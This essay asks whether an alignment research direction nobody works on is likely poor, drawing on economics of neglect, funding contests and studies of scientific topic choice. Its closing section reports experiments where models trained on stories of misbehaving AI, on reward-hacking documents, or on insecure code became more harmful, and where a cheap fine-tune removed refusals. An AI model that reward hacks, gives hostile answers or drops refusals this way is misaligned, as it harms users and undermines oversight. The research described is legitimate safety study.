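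By Yudkowsky's rough figures, such a treatment could help about 3 per cent of Americans for around $1,000 each. A sceptic might have told him not to bother, because if it worked, some company would surely already be selling it. This is the banknote argument again, and Yudkowsky answers that it conflates two different claims.

Inexploitability is defined in terms of one unit, such as dollars. A system is inexploitable in dollars for a person if no strategy they can think of and carry out would knowably bring in much more money than other people are getting. This is usually the case where many capable people compete hard for the same thing.

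Adequacy is judged at a rate of exchange between two units, such as dollars and lives saved. A system is adequate at a given rate if the people in it already take the opportunities to convert one unit into the other at that rate. Yudkowsky's example is a part of society that is "adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000". If people could achieve that rate but do worse, the system is inadequate. Anyone calling a system adequate has to give the rate, because every system falls short of some imaginable rate.

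Medicine may well be inexploitable for money and esteem, since many people build their careers around getting them. Yudkowsky did not expect the bulbs to make him rich or famous, but he could still hope to find a better treatment for his wife, because no large group of specialists was competing to cure her.

The three properties are largely independent. Efficiency does imply inexploitability in one respect, because nobody can expect to profit from trading on efficient prices. Boomville shows that a market can be inexploitable without being efficient. Prices can also be efficient while an institution is grossly inadequate. Yudkowsky and many economists thought that Japan's central bank was creating too little money. Japanese share prices rose sharply as soon as a change of policy became known, which suggests that investors had already understood the problem. But only the bank could fix it,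 and Yudkowsky estimates that its delay cost trillions of dollars.

A system can be adequate without being efficient or inexploitable. Boomville might house all its residents at a reasonable building cost even if the houses sell at foolish prices. A health service might vaccinate every child within its budget while one shrewd supplier earns far more from it than any competitor.

### Researchers and funders

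Yudkowsky uses a deliberately oversimplified model of academia to show how a competitive system can leave large benefits untouched. In the model, every project needs a researcher and a funder. Researchers want citations, and somebody is virtually certain to take any clearly visible project that offers at least two per workday, such as 80 citations for 40 days' work. The average is far lower, perhaps 10 citations for a year's work.

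Suppose that funders care only about health and will pay for any project that produces a quality-adjusted life year, roughly a year of life in full health, for $100 or less. A project then gets done if it meets that threshold and also promises enough citations to attract researchers. A project that would produce a thousand such years per dollar, but few citations, stays undone because no researcher wants to work on it.

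This gap is easy to close, because one researcher who cares more about health than about citations will take the project, and the funders will gladly pay for it. A second will take the next best project, which might produce 500 years per dollar, and each additional researcher will leave fewer projects undone.

Now suppose that funders want prestige instead. Yudkowsky measures it in microHawkings, each a millionth of the prestige of being associated with Stephen Hawking. Somebody will fund any visible project that offers at least 20 microHawkings per dollar, a rate at which the full association would cost $50,000. Projects that offer enough citations and enough prestige still get done. But a project that offers neither does not get done, even if it would produce 100 years of healthy life per dollar, because an altruistic researcher cannot find a funder for it and an altruistic funder cannot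 find a qualified researcher.

The model gives these outcomes for a project with large benefits:

| What else the project offers | No altruists | One altruistic researcher | One altruistic funder | One of each, in contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations and prestige | Done | Done | Done | Done |
| Prestige only | Not done | Done | Not done | Done |
| Citations only | Not done | Not done | Done | Done |
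| Neither | Not done | Not done | Not done | Done |

Two faults are much harder to repair than one, because the people who could repair them have to find each other. Suppose that one researcher in 100 and one funder in 50 would accept a project that offers neither citations nor prestige. If researchers and funders met at random, only one meeting in 5,000 would bring two such people together. They would find each other more often if they went to the same conferences or read the same forum. Yudkowsky notes that academia is far worse at matching researchers with funders than the stock market is at matching buyers with sellers, so some projects may not get done even when there are both researchers and funders who would accept them.

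He also warns people who discover such a gap not to expect a welcome. If an institution is supposed to cook omelettes and cooks terrible ones, someone who cooks better omelettes will not take it over, because everyone in it is competing as hard as they can for something else. Its researchers are trying to get into prestigious journals, and its funders already have thousands of applicants who look safer.

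### Which claim the sceptic needs

Someone who infers that an alignment research direction must be poor because nobody is working on it is assuming that the field is adequate. The relevant rate is progress on alignment per researcher-year, measured by what one more researcher-year would achieve in the directions people already work on. If the field is adequate at that rate, it has already taken up every direction that would do better. Efficiency in the strict sense doesn't apply, because research directions have no prices. Inexploitability may well hold, but it isn't enough to support the inference.

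Suppose a year's work in an established direction yields three papers and two units of progress, while a year in a direction nobody works on would yield one paper and six units. Employers and funders count papers. Hundreds of capable people compete for the jobs and grants, and none of them can find a way to publish much more than the others. The field is inexploitable in papers, jobs and grants, yet nobody works on the direction that would produce three times as much progress. Stronger competition would only make it harder for someone who publishes one paper a year to keep a job.

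Competition for a reward makes a field adequate only to the extent that the reward follows progress, as it did in the rush to apply BERT. A sceptic who points out that grants are hard to win, or that the field is full of clever people, has not shown that rewards follow progress. Evidence about what employers and funders reward would be more relevant.

The sceptic can still argue that a newcomer will not build a career on the research direction. That may be good career advice, but it does not settle whether the work is worth doing.

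A better reply for the sceptic is that alignment research has altruists among both its researchers and its funders. If many of them care mainly about the outcome and know one another, the last column of the table applies, and even a direction with no other reward will get support. This is a fair objection to applying the model unchanged, but the model assumes that everyone can see how large a project's benefits are. Altruists who cannot tell which unexplored directions are promising will not support them, even if they know one another well.

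Scott Aaronson, in *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, asks whether his own field, theoretical computer science, is inadequate. It has many well-defined open problems, almost no barriers to entry, and gives credit even to complete outsiders who solve one. Yet outsiders invented quantum computing and Bitcoin, although theorists had laid some of the foundations for both. Aaronson wonders whether the field values displays of mathematical skill too highly compared with simple but revolutionary ideas. Its members founded a conference partly to correct this, but the conference came to closely resemble the rest of the field. One of his readers suggested a simpler explanation for quantum computing, that it needed mathematics physicists understood better. Either way, the field missed two major opportunities despite low barriers to entry and strong competition for credit.

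### What became of the light bulbs

Yudkowsky concedes that anyone who relaxes their self-scepticism even slightly can invent an argument that almost anything is inadequate. His own model makes this easy. The advocate of any neglected idea can say that researchers want citations, funders want prestige, and the idea brings neither, but this is also true of worthless ideas.

His remedy is to check, and he did some checking on the bulbs himself. After searching online, he bought a used collection of papers on winter depression for $6, and found no experiment with much more light. Even then, he would have hesitated to bet heavily either way on whether somebody had already published one.

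*100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder* (Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues, 2021) describes a trial inspired by his book. It randomly assigned 62 patients to four weeks with either a standard light box for 30 minutes a day or 40 to 70 bright LED bulbs at home for at least six hours a day. From a starting score of about 27 points, patients improved by 11.6 points with the bulbs and 13.2 with the light boxes. The trial had no placebo group and was too small to detect a moderate difference between the treatments.

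The bulbs gave off far more light than the boxes, but they hung further away, so an average of only about 1,400 to 1,800 lux reached the patients' eyes. Those who received more than the median amount improved by 16.7 points, and the others by 8.9. This fits Yudkowsky's idea that more light works better, but it is weak evidence because the brightness depended on the patients' rooms and where they hung the bulbs. The trial also did not test his original claim, which was about people light boxes had not helped.

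The idea was also less new than he supposed. *Improvement in Fatigue, Sleepiness, and Health-Related Quality of Life with Bright Light* describes light rooms, which researchers at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm first designed for experiments on hormones. Sandkühler and colleagues count four earlier studies that used such rooms to treat winter depression, with sessions of up to two hours. They suggest that nobody had tried lighting patients' homes all day because so much light was prohibitively expensive before LEDs improved. If they are right, the treatment had only just become affordable, and researchers had not overlooked it.

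Other evidence on brightness is mixed. Meesters, Dekker and colleagues (2011), in *Low-intensity blue-enriched white light (750 lux) and standard bright light*, found that 750 lux of bluish light worked as well as the standard 10,000 lux. But *BioClock*, the protocol for a new trial, cites analyses of around 20 earlier trials in which the greatest benefit came from at least 2,500 lux. According to *Bright Light Therapy in Psychiatric Disorders*, a review from March 2026, most clinical protocols still use 10,000 lux for 30 minutes. However, Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, describe a planned trial that would fill a room in the patient's home with parallel beams, similar to sunlight.

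The bulbs are therefore weak evidence that medicine had overlooked a much better treatment, but better evidence for the model of researchers and funders. Clinics had both light rooms and light boxes, yet according to Sandkühler and colleagues, nobody had ever compared the two. The price of LEDs cannot explain that. The comparison happened once interested researchers got funding from a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism, and a private donor.

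Yudkowsky has stronger examples, such as infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors insert into large veins. These infections used to kill about 60,000 American patients a year. A five-item checklist, with steps as simple as washing hands, could cut infections by half or more, but hospitals took many years to start using it widely. When some finally did, infections fell by 43 per cent nationwide. There was already proof that the checklist worked while hospitals neglected it, so this case doesn't depend on a story about incentives. Such proof is seldom available for a research direction that nobody has tried.

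### Who can tell

Aaronson doubts that inadequate equilibria explain most failures. In his own struggles with bureaucracies, about two thirds of the time he traced the problem to one person who could have solved it without harming anyone and chose not to. A reader of another review replied that this explanation is incomplete, because something must also protect that person from being replaced by someone better. Both explanations could apply in a research field. If one obstinate grant officer is blocking a direction, a second funder might be enough to open it up. A direction that offers neither papers nor prestige needs changes on both sides.

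In *Why Be Contrarian?* on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson accepts Yudkowsky's account of broken institutions and calls the discussion excellent, but points out that it mostly helps people who can act without those institutions. Yudkowsky could hang up bulbs without asking anyone. Most people who want to open a research direction lack that advantage, because they need salaries, colleagues and readers, and have to get them through the same institutions as everyone else. The bulb trial partly answers this, because a small team with outside money did manage it. But it was a single study lasting one winter, and anyone starting a direction that needs dozens of people for years would have to persuade many more funders and employers.

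Hanson's other objection is that the existence of broken institutions does not show that Yudkowsky's readers can pick the right side when experts disagree. Scott Alexander makes the same objection in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017). People should trust their own opinion over an institution's only under certain conditions, but judging whether those conditions hold also requires trusting their own opinion, and so on without end. Yudkowsky's answer depends partly on his readers being more rational than average. Alexander compares this to a financial advice book that tells everyone to buy lots of shares but comes in a package addressed only to Warren Buffett. He adds that deferring to general experience has real benefits that are easy to miss. It never made Alexander's father rich, but it kept his father from buying a time-share each time a salesman had convinced him.

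*Comment on SSC's Review of Inadequate Equilibria*, a reply on LessWrong, holds that the way to learn when to trust experts is to study how particular systems fail. The blogger at Bayesian Investor takes a similar middle position in *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017). The blogger is not convinced that deference is generally harmful, but thinks the book of the same name helps identify important areas where it is.

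This reply has some force when applied to research directions. To find out whether a field rewards a certain kind of work, someone can look at who gets hired, which proposals win grants and what reasons reviewers give for rejection. They can do this without believing they are more rational than other people.

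## How many people can judge a research direction

The first condition for an efficient market is many informed actors. For a research direction, these are the people able to judge it, and their number is N in the formula for how far neglect counts as evidence. The size of the field is a poor substitute for N. A judge has to know the direction's methods well enough to guess what several years of work would produce, know roughly what others have tried, and have spent some time thinking about the direction. A field of a thousand people may contain two hundred who could judge a new way of inspecting a neural network, but only four who could judge a proposal in the mathematics of decision-making.

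Investors have a milder version of this problem. An analyst who moves from oil companies to airlines must learn new facts but can keep most of the same method, and the value of any share can be expressed in money. Alignment researchers have no common unit for comparing a theorem with an experiment, so knowing one direction well helps them less in judging another.

### The size of the field

In 2025, 68 organisations working on technical AI safety had about 620 full-time staff between them, a number that had grown by roughly a fifth a year since 2010. This leaves out many academics who do similar work under another name, and it includes only 85 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A broader definition gives a much larger field. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts more than 500 full-time staff on a single agenda, iterative alignment, most of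 them in the company teams that turn a raw language model into a usable one. Its estimates for other agendas are far lower:

| Agenda | What its researchers try to do | Full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model step by step to improve its outputs | Over 500 |
| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a trained network | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Break a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts | 50–100 |
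| Extracting latent knowledge | Find out what a model knows but does not reveal | 20–40 |
| Control | Get useful work safely out of a model that may be trying to do harm | 5–50 |
| Data poisoning defence | Keep malicious examples out of the training data | 5–20 |
| Hyperstition studies | Test whether stories about AI in the training data shape a model's behaviour | 1–10 |

These figures are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the agendas. Some researchers appear under several agendas, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. In the comments on *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, someone from the company AE Studio pointed out that the company's entry listed real work under invented titles. The reviewers also admit that they mostly capture problems people can already write papers about, so they have probably missed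 some of the smallest directions.

If nobody is working on a research direction, its judges have to come from neighbouring agendas. A few hundred people study the insides of neural networks and could judge a new idea in sparse coding. Far fewer could judge an idea in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goals and decisions. The organisations devoted to that subject had about eight staff in total in 2025, though some university researchers could judge the idea too.

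AI safety is growing fast, but mostly by adding junior researchers. Its research fellowships will probably train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, several times the 2025 staff of the 68 organisations. Few of them will be able to assess an unfamiliar direction straight away, and the field is short of senior researchers to teach them. The number of people who can judge a difficult proposal therefore grows more slowly than the field.

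Researchers outside the AI companies also need a funder to judge their direction worth supporting. Only about 30 to 60 grantmakers worldwide work on AI safety, and together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year. One foundation, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), probably supplies well over half of the philanthropic money. Jake Mendel, one of its grantmakers, has written that when the foundation is not doing something, it is often because its staff have not had time to think about it much. If so, the lack of a grant is weak evidence that anyone examined the direction and rejected it.

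### Asking the experts

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) shows how few people may be able to judge a research direction, although it was not designed to measure this. The team divided research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written important papers in those areas, to rate the areas they knew. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 people responded, providing 546 assessments, or about five per area. The ranking required at least three ratings on each of two questions, and 29 areas received too few to be included.

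The experts answered both questions on a scale from 1 to 5. For importance, they rated their agreement that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. For tractability, they rated their agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

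Forecasting which new abilities will emerge as models grow came first, with ratings of 5.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, which multiply to a score of 21.25. The next three were tests of whether models could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons (20.22), tests for deception and related behaviour (20.19), and tools for monitoring AI agents (19.70). Only three people rated the importance of forecasting. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, it would have scored 19.83 and come third.

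O'Brien and colleagues think tests of dangerous capabilities get too little funding for their importance. Thirty-one respondents to their survey favoured the group of approaches that includes these tests, and five of them wrote that the main obstacle was a lack of money for talented staff. But the survey did not measure spending, and its examples include $25 million in Open Philanthropy grants for testing AI agents on realistic tasks. The areas that most clearly needed more money were those the experts thought important but too hard to tackle with $10 million. Controlling access to models and securing their interfaces scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, and protecting the software supply chain scored 4.57 and 3.00.

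All but one of the 53 experts rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions, so people who know the field think it has plenty of openings. They may have favoured their own subjects, but O'Brien and colleagues could not check this because the answers were anonymous. More tellingly, respondents proposed 16 research directions missing from the list, even though about 15 experts had already helped to refine it. O'Brien and colleagues also found the experts mainly through published papers, and this method cannot find judges for a direction nobody has published on.

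### Judges who make the same mistakes

A field gains less from additional judges if they tend to be wrong together. Suppose N people estimate the value of a direction, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. With a correlation of 0.1, five judges are worth 3.6 independent ones, fifty are worth 8.5, and 600 are worth 9.9. No number of judges is ever worth more than ten. With a correlation of 0.3, the limit is 3.3.

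Nobody has measured this correlation for alignment researchers, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. Many of them enter the field through a fellowship, where a senior researcher teaches them what a good problem looks like. Because senior researchers are scarce, a few people pass on their taste to many newcomers. Researchers who need outside money write proposals for the same few dozen grantmakers. Coefficient Giving also avoids some categories of project entirely because of how it wants to position itself, and researchers in those categories have no other funder of similar size.

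AI companies may also influence which topics researchers choose. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences for keywords. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 were about AI safety, but only ten concerned threats to users' thinking or mental health. Two of the ten dealt with addiction to AI systems, and none with people losing skills by relying on them. They suggest that academics follow the companies' priorities because the companies have the computing power and hire much of the talent. They also mention regulation, commercial interests, and the appeal of problems that are easy to measure and quick to publish on.

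They say this list relies heavily on their own perception. A keyword search of computing conferences would also miss studies in psychology journals, where researchers may be better placed to study such harms. Even so, a community that produces two thousand papers a year did not cover a subject that newspapers discuss regularly.

### How a field adds up opinions

Markets give more weight to the opinions of wealthier traders. In Breugem's example, the price was the plain average of the traders' probabilities because the three groups were equally wealthy. If their wealth had differed, each trader's opinion would have counted in proportion to the trader's money. Money moves towards people who forecast well, so their opinions gain weight.

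Suppose ten traders with equal wealth and the same attitude to risk as in that example bet on a series of yes-or-no questions. Nine always put the probability at 50 per cent. The tenth knows the subject, gives one answer a probability of 80 per cent each time, and is right eight times out of ten. This expert's share of the money grows from 10 per cent to 43 per cent after ten questions and 84 per cent after twenty. By then the price is close to the expert's opinion, although the other nine traders still know nothing about the subject. In a field where everyone's opinion counted equally, the expert's opinion would still have only 10 per cent of the weight.

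In 2024 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued on LessWrong that research fields work more like the second case. Wentworth thinks researchers of roughly median competence largely determine which ideas spread, because they far outnumber the best researchers. In Wentworth's example, most members of a field have a poor grasp of statistics. The best researchers can see that a popular result is worthless, but the others go on repeating it. Wentworth points out that some researchers warned about bad statistical methods long before the replication crisis, in which many published findings failed when others repeated the studies, and that their warnings changed little.

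If Wentworth is right, a field can get worse at judging research directions as it grows, because an influx of weaker researchers lowers the median skill. A small, selective community could then judge better than a large one.

One weakness of the argument is that researchers do not have equal influence. Senior people decide who gets jobs, grants and places at conferences, and the best researchers are probably overrepresented among them. But their influence depends on reputation, which tracks good judgement only where results soon show who was right. The argument also covers only how ideas spread. It can explain why a direction stays small after two or three good researchers have started working on it, but not why nobody has worked on a direction at all.

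### Problems that decision-makers cannot see

Few people can judge some research directions because the problems they address are hard to recognise. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it, as with a model that helps people build biological weapons. They are unlikely to allow the release of an AI system while such a problem remains unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may release a system without realising the problem exists. Dai adds that researchers and funders are also more likely to overlook illegible problems, and therefore neglect them.

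Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, argues that solving a legible problem removes a reason to delay very powerful AI, which leaves less time to solve the illegible ones. He concludes that work on legible problems may have little value or even do harm. Making an illegible problem legible would, in his view, be almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution.

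Several readers doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Dai answered that the argument could be restated to cover only safety problems that actually delay releases. This makes the argument valid, but it may then apply to few problems.

Another objection, which Dai attributes to Paul Christiano, is that solving a legible problem may be a necessary step towards solving an illegible one. For instance, training today's models on people's ratings of their answers may teach researchers how to supervise more capable systems later. A reader added that problems often become legible because someone has demonstrated them in an experiment, which also makes them easier to work on. Researchers who then moved elsewhere would leave just when they could make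 the most progress.

The objection most relevant to neglected directions is that more legible problems may also tend to be more important. The reader who raised it suspected that many neglected problems deserve their neglect, and asked for examples. Dai had deliberately left them out, reasoning that most readers would think an illegible problem wasn't real, but an advocate of a worthless idea could give the same reason. A follow-up post, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, lists examples, including the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy, which Dai considers still largely illegible and therefore neglected.

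Dai was also surprised that nobody seemed to have written down such a simple argument in the two or three decades since people began to take the dangers of AI seriously. One reader replied that a field has far more possible next steps than specialists to try them, so easy discoveries can go unmade while people make difficult ones. Others thought that many people had already been reasoning this way, and one pointed to a 2023 talk by the alignment researcher Buck Shlegeris. If they were right, a newcomer searching for a written version would have wrongly concluded that nobody had thought of the argument.

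### Twenty thousand genes

Human genetics suggests that a shortage of judges is not the only reason good research directions go unworked, even in very large fields. People have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and tens of thousands of biomedical researchers could study them. The Human Genome Project, completed in 2003, gave all these researchers the same list of genes to choose from. Yet most of their work concerns about a tenth of those genes.

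In a 2018 paper in PLOS Biology, Thomas Stoeger and colleagues investigated why. They collected about 430 features of each gene, such as its length, the chemical properties of its protein and how active it is in common laboratory cells. They trained a machine-learning model to predict how many papers researchers had published on each gene. About 15 features were enough for good predictions. With information about related genes in laboratory animals, the model could also predict when researchers had first described a gene and how much money the US National Institutes of Health had spent on it.

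Many of the features that predicted how much attention a gene received made it easy to study with the methods of the 1980s and 1990s. Researchers started with the convenient genes and stayed with them, neglecting others with strong links to disease. Stoeger and colleagues also found that junior scientists who worked on the least-studied genes were about half as likely to later lead a laboratory.

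In a 2024 follow-up in the journal eLife, Reese Richardson, Stoeger and colleagues examined hundreds of experiments that measure most or all human genes at once. They found that these experiments regularly turn up little-studied genes, but researchers drop those genes when they decide which ones to feature in the titles and abstracts of their papers. Scientists who cite the papers seldom take up the dropped genes either. Of 45 proposed explanations for such choices, 33 were significantly associated with them. A lack of interest among readers does not seem to be the reason, since papers on little-studied genes may even attract more citations than others.

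These are correlations, and many of the neglected genes may be unimportant. But a shortage of people cannot explain the pattern. Ignorance cannot explain it in the follow-up either, because the researchers had found evidence for the genes they left out in their own data. In the formula, N was large, but the chance that any one person would act was very small. Most laboratories had also inherited their choice of genes from the same early work, so a gene that was hard to study in 1990 could remain neglected decades later, even after better methods had made it much easier to study.

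## What it costs to act on a research idea

The laboratories that dropped little-studied genes already had evidence that those genes mattered, but following it up could have meant learning new methods and finding new funding. An investor who spots an underpriced share, by contrast, can buy it in seconds for a small fee, without anybody's permission, and can sell it within the hour. A researcher who wants to open a new direction may have to learn a new subject, win a grant, find collaborators and pay for computing power. In AI research, they may also need a company to let them train or inspect its models. If the direction fails, they keep some of the skills but lose the years they spent on it.

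In an invented example, a researcher with four years of funding makes one unit of progress a year in an established direction. A new direction takes a year of retraining to enter, then has a 20 per cent chance of yielding three units a year and otherwise yields nothing. Staying produces four units and switching produces 0.2 × 3 × 3 = 1.8 units on average, so the researcher stays.

Now suppose a three-month pilot, run before any retraining, would show whether the new direction works. The researcher would switch only if it did, and could expect 0.2 × 3 × 2.75 + 0.8 × 3.75 = 4.65 units, which is better than staying. The chance that a researcher is in a position to act, c in the formula for weighing neglect, therefore depends heavily on how much time and money the first informative test takes. Where it takes a lot, researchers will sensibly leave many directions alone, including some that would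 have turned out three times as good as their current work.

### The price of a new topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) measures how much money it takes to move scientists to a new topic. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) normally lets researchers propose almost anything related to health, but it sometimes sets money aside for a call for proposals on a particular subject. Myers compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier papers, using software that rates two documents as similar if they share many terms, especially rare ones. Roughly 140,000 potential applicants yielded 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call, and the scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800.

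Calls with more money also attract more rivals, which makes scientists look less interested in money than they are. Myers therefore estimated how many competitors each scientist would expect. Allowing for this raised the estimated effect of money by about 70 per cent. Even then, moving a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's past work raised the chance of an application about four times as much as adding one standard deviation of money. The effect of similarity is concentrated among the closest matches. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top percentile of similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th.

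Myers concluded that a scientist would want about four times the expected funding to accept a topic one standard deviation further from their current work. The abstract of an early version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave the amount as an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a small distance. For someone who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys next and testing a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. Myers (2023) gives the elasticity as about 0.1 in lecture slides called *The Economics of Science*, so 10 per cent more money changes the topic by about 1 per cent.

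This price covers everything that makes scientists reluctant to change topics, including specialised knowledge, attachment to a subject, and laboratory equipment, single pieces of which often cost over $100,000. It may be somewhat too high. NIH staff told Myers that they use calls partly to fill gaps in what the agency funds. If scientists dislike those topics for other reasons and the agency offers more money for them, scientists will seem less responsive to money than they really are.

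Scientists who won funding through the calls kept to their new research direction afterwards. Myers found that the calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the extra cost of steering research. A funder can get a neglected topic covered, but at a high price per scientist.

Nobody has made a similar estimate for alignment research. The figure is probably lower there, because most of the work needs computers instead of laboratories, and many of the researchers are young and have less to give up. But *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that changing discipline already counts against people when they apply for a PhD, before they have a reputation or a network to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of this penalty, but a newcomer to an unworked direction can't get one, because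 nobody publishes in it. Admissions committees may have reason for their caution, since those who switched and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional work.

### The price of asking for money

Most people who change direction also have to apply for funding. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) uses a survey of 4,003 professors at about 150 large American research institutions. On average, the professors expected to spend 18.5 hours a week on research and 4.5 on raising money, so fundraising would take about a fifth of the time they could otherwise spend on research. IFP, an American think tank, reports that researchers wait months and sometimes years to hear about a federal grant application.

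Applying for funding is also a contest, so the effort one researcher puts in depends on what the others do. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) models a funder that can support only a fraction of the proposed projects. Each researcher has a project of a certain scientific value and decides how strong a proposal to write. A stronger proposal takes more time away from research, though a strong proposal is easier to write when the idea is better. Some of that time improves the idea, but the rest is wasted because the funder has no use for the proposal itself.

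In the simplest version of the model, reviewers rank proposals perfectly. Every project above some threshold value wins, and nobody below the threshold applies. The winners still have to write strong proposals, because the researcher just below the threshold would be willing to waste effort up to the full value of the grant if that were enough to win it. When the funder supports fewer projects, the threshold rises. The researcher just below it then has a better idea and would work harder for the grant, so the winners have to work harder too.

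Gross and Bergstrom illustrate the model with projects worth between 25 and 100 points, of which the low-value ones are the most common, and they assume that researchers recover a third of the effort of writing. With perfect ranking, their formulas give these averages:

| Share of projects funded | Value of a funded project | Research lost to writing, per funded project | The same, if a grant also brings prestige worth 25 |
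|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 66 | 38 | 58 |
| 15% | 81 | 63 | 85 |

A stricter funder gets better projects, but the waste grows faster than the projects' value. In the bottom right-hand case, researchers give up more science to win the grants than the grants pay for. They still apply because the prestige makes it worthwhile for them personally.

Gross and Bergstrom chose these numbers for illustration and did not fit them to data. Real reviewers also make mistakes, which reduces the waste because applicants gain less from polishing a proposal when the panel may not notice. The more robust result is that a contest eventually loses most of its benefit as awards become scarcer. Australia's medical research council halved the length of its application form in 2014, and researchers then spent more time on their applications, which supports the idea that competition drives the effort. Gross and Bergstrom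 suggest drawing lots among all proposals that pass a modest standard, which would limit the waste but fund somewhat weaker projects on average.

One of the model's assumptions probably fails for research directions no one has worked on. A good idea is easier to turn into a strong proposal when reviewers know the subject and the applicant has early results. In a new direction, the applicant has to explain from scratch why the question matters and often has no results. A good idea there may therefore take more work to propose than a mediocre one in a familiar area.

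Bertolotti and colleagues also estimated how much science loses because money and time go to the wrong people. They could not measure professors' output of knowledge directly, so they asked how much salary each would hypothetically give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents for a dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. Professors who think they can do more with a dollar should offer more for it, so the researchers could infer from the answers how productive professors believe they are. After adjusting for field and other characteristics, this self-assessed productivity was about 30 times as high at the 90th percentile as at the 10th.

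The team then calculated that output would rise by 130 to 160 per cent if a planner redistributed the existing money and duties within each broad field. Almost all of the gain would come from moving money. To get the same gain without redistribution, total research budgets would have to grow by about 40 per cent, or $14 billion a year.

Bertolotti and colleagues call these gains plausible upper bounds, with good reason. Only 3.3 per cent of the professors they emailed completed the survey, although those who did resembled the rest in their grants and publications. The estimates rest on what professors believe about themselves, and a real planner would not know which of them are right. The model also leaves out any change in what each professor works on, so it cannot be used to estimate how much a field would gain from opening new directions. The results do suggest that many people who could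 make good use of money do not have it, and such people are unlikely to act on their ideas.

### A costly test and a cheap one

Two recent cases in alignment research show how far cost explains what people try. The expensive one concerns the text in language models' training data. In March 2025 Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published *Self-Fulfilling Misalignment Data Might Be Poisoning Our AI Models*. Turner argued that a model trained on many stories and essays about AI turning against people may learn to behave like the AI in them. Others had raised this worry before. Turner proposed that developers filter out such text or add more text about well-behaved AI, and he called for experiments.

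A direct test has to change the data used in a model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of its training, and then compare the model with one pretrained on different data. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. A small model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens, needs about 2 × 10^22 operations. This costs roughly $30,000 on Nvidia H100 chips rented for $2 an hour each and running at 40 per cent of their top speed. A comparison needs several such runs and people who know how to carry them out. A leading company's main model can take a thousand times as much computation.

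There were cheaper ways to test Turner's idea. In January 2025, researchers at Anthropic had further trained a finished model on invented documents about reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Documents describing AI systems that reward hack made the model more likely to do it too. This supported the idea, but training briefly on such documents at the end may have a different effect from mixing them into all of a model's training data.

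Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran the larger test and published it as *Alignment Pretraining* in January 2026, about ten months after Turner's post. They pretrained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaviour. Adding documents about misbehaving AI made the models choose harmful actions more often, while adding documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. The later training that turns a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them. The expense probably helps explain why so few people worked on the question (between one and ten full-time staff, according to the 2025 review of the field), but a small team still answered it for small models.

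Emergent misalignment was cheap to study. In the paper of that name, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving the finished model a little extra training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes code with security holes and does not warn the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, for instance that AI should enslave humans, whereas the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the bad code alone did not cause it.

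OpenAI charged $25 per million tokens for this kind of training. If the examples averaged 300 tokens, one run cost about $45. Anyone with an account and a credit card could have done it, yet Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible experimental results and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

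This had been overlooked only briefly, because OpenAI had allowed customers to fine-tune GPT-4o for only about six months. But researchers had been fine-tuning chat models to misbehave since 2023, when Qi and colleagues got an earlier OpenAI model to comply with harmful requests by training it on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Researchers were already running experiments close to the ones that could have revealed a broader change in character, but almost nobody looked for such a change because almost nobody expected it.

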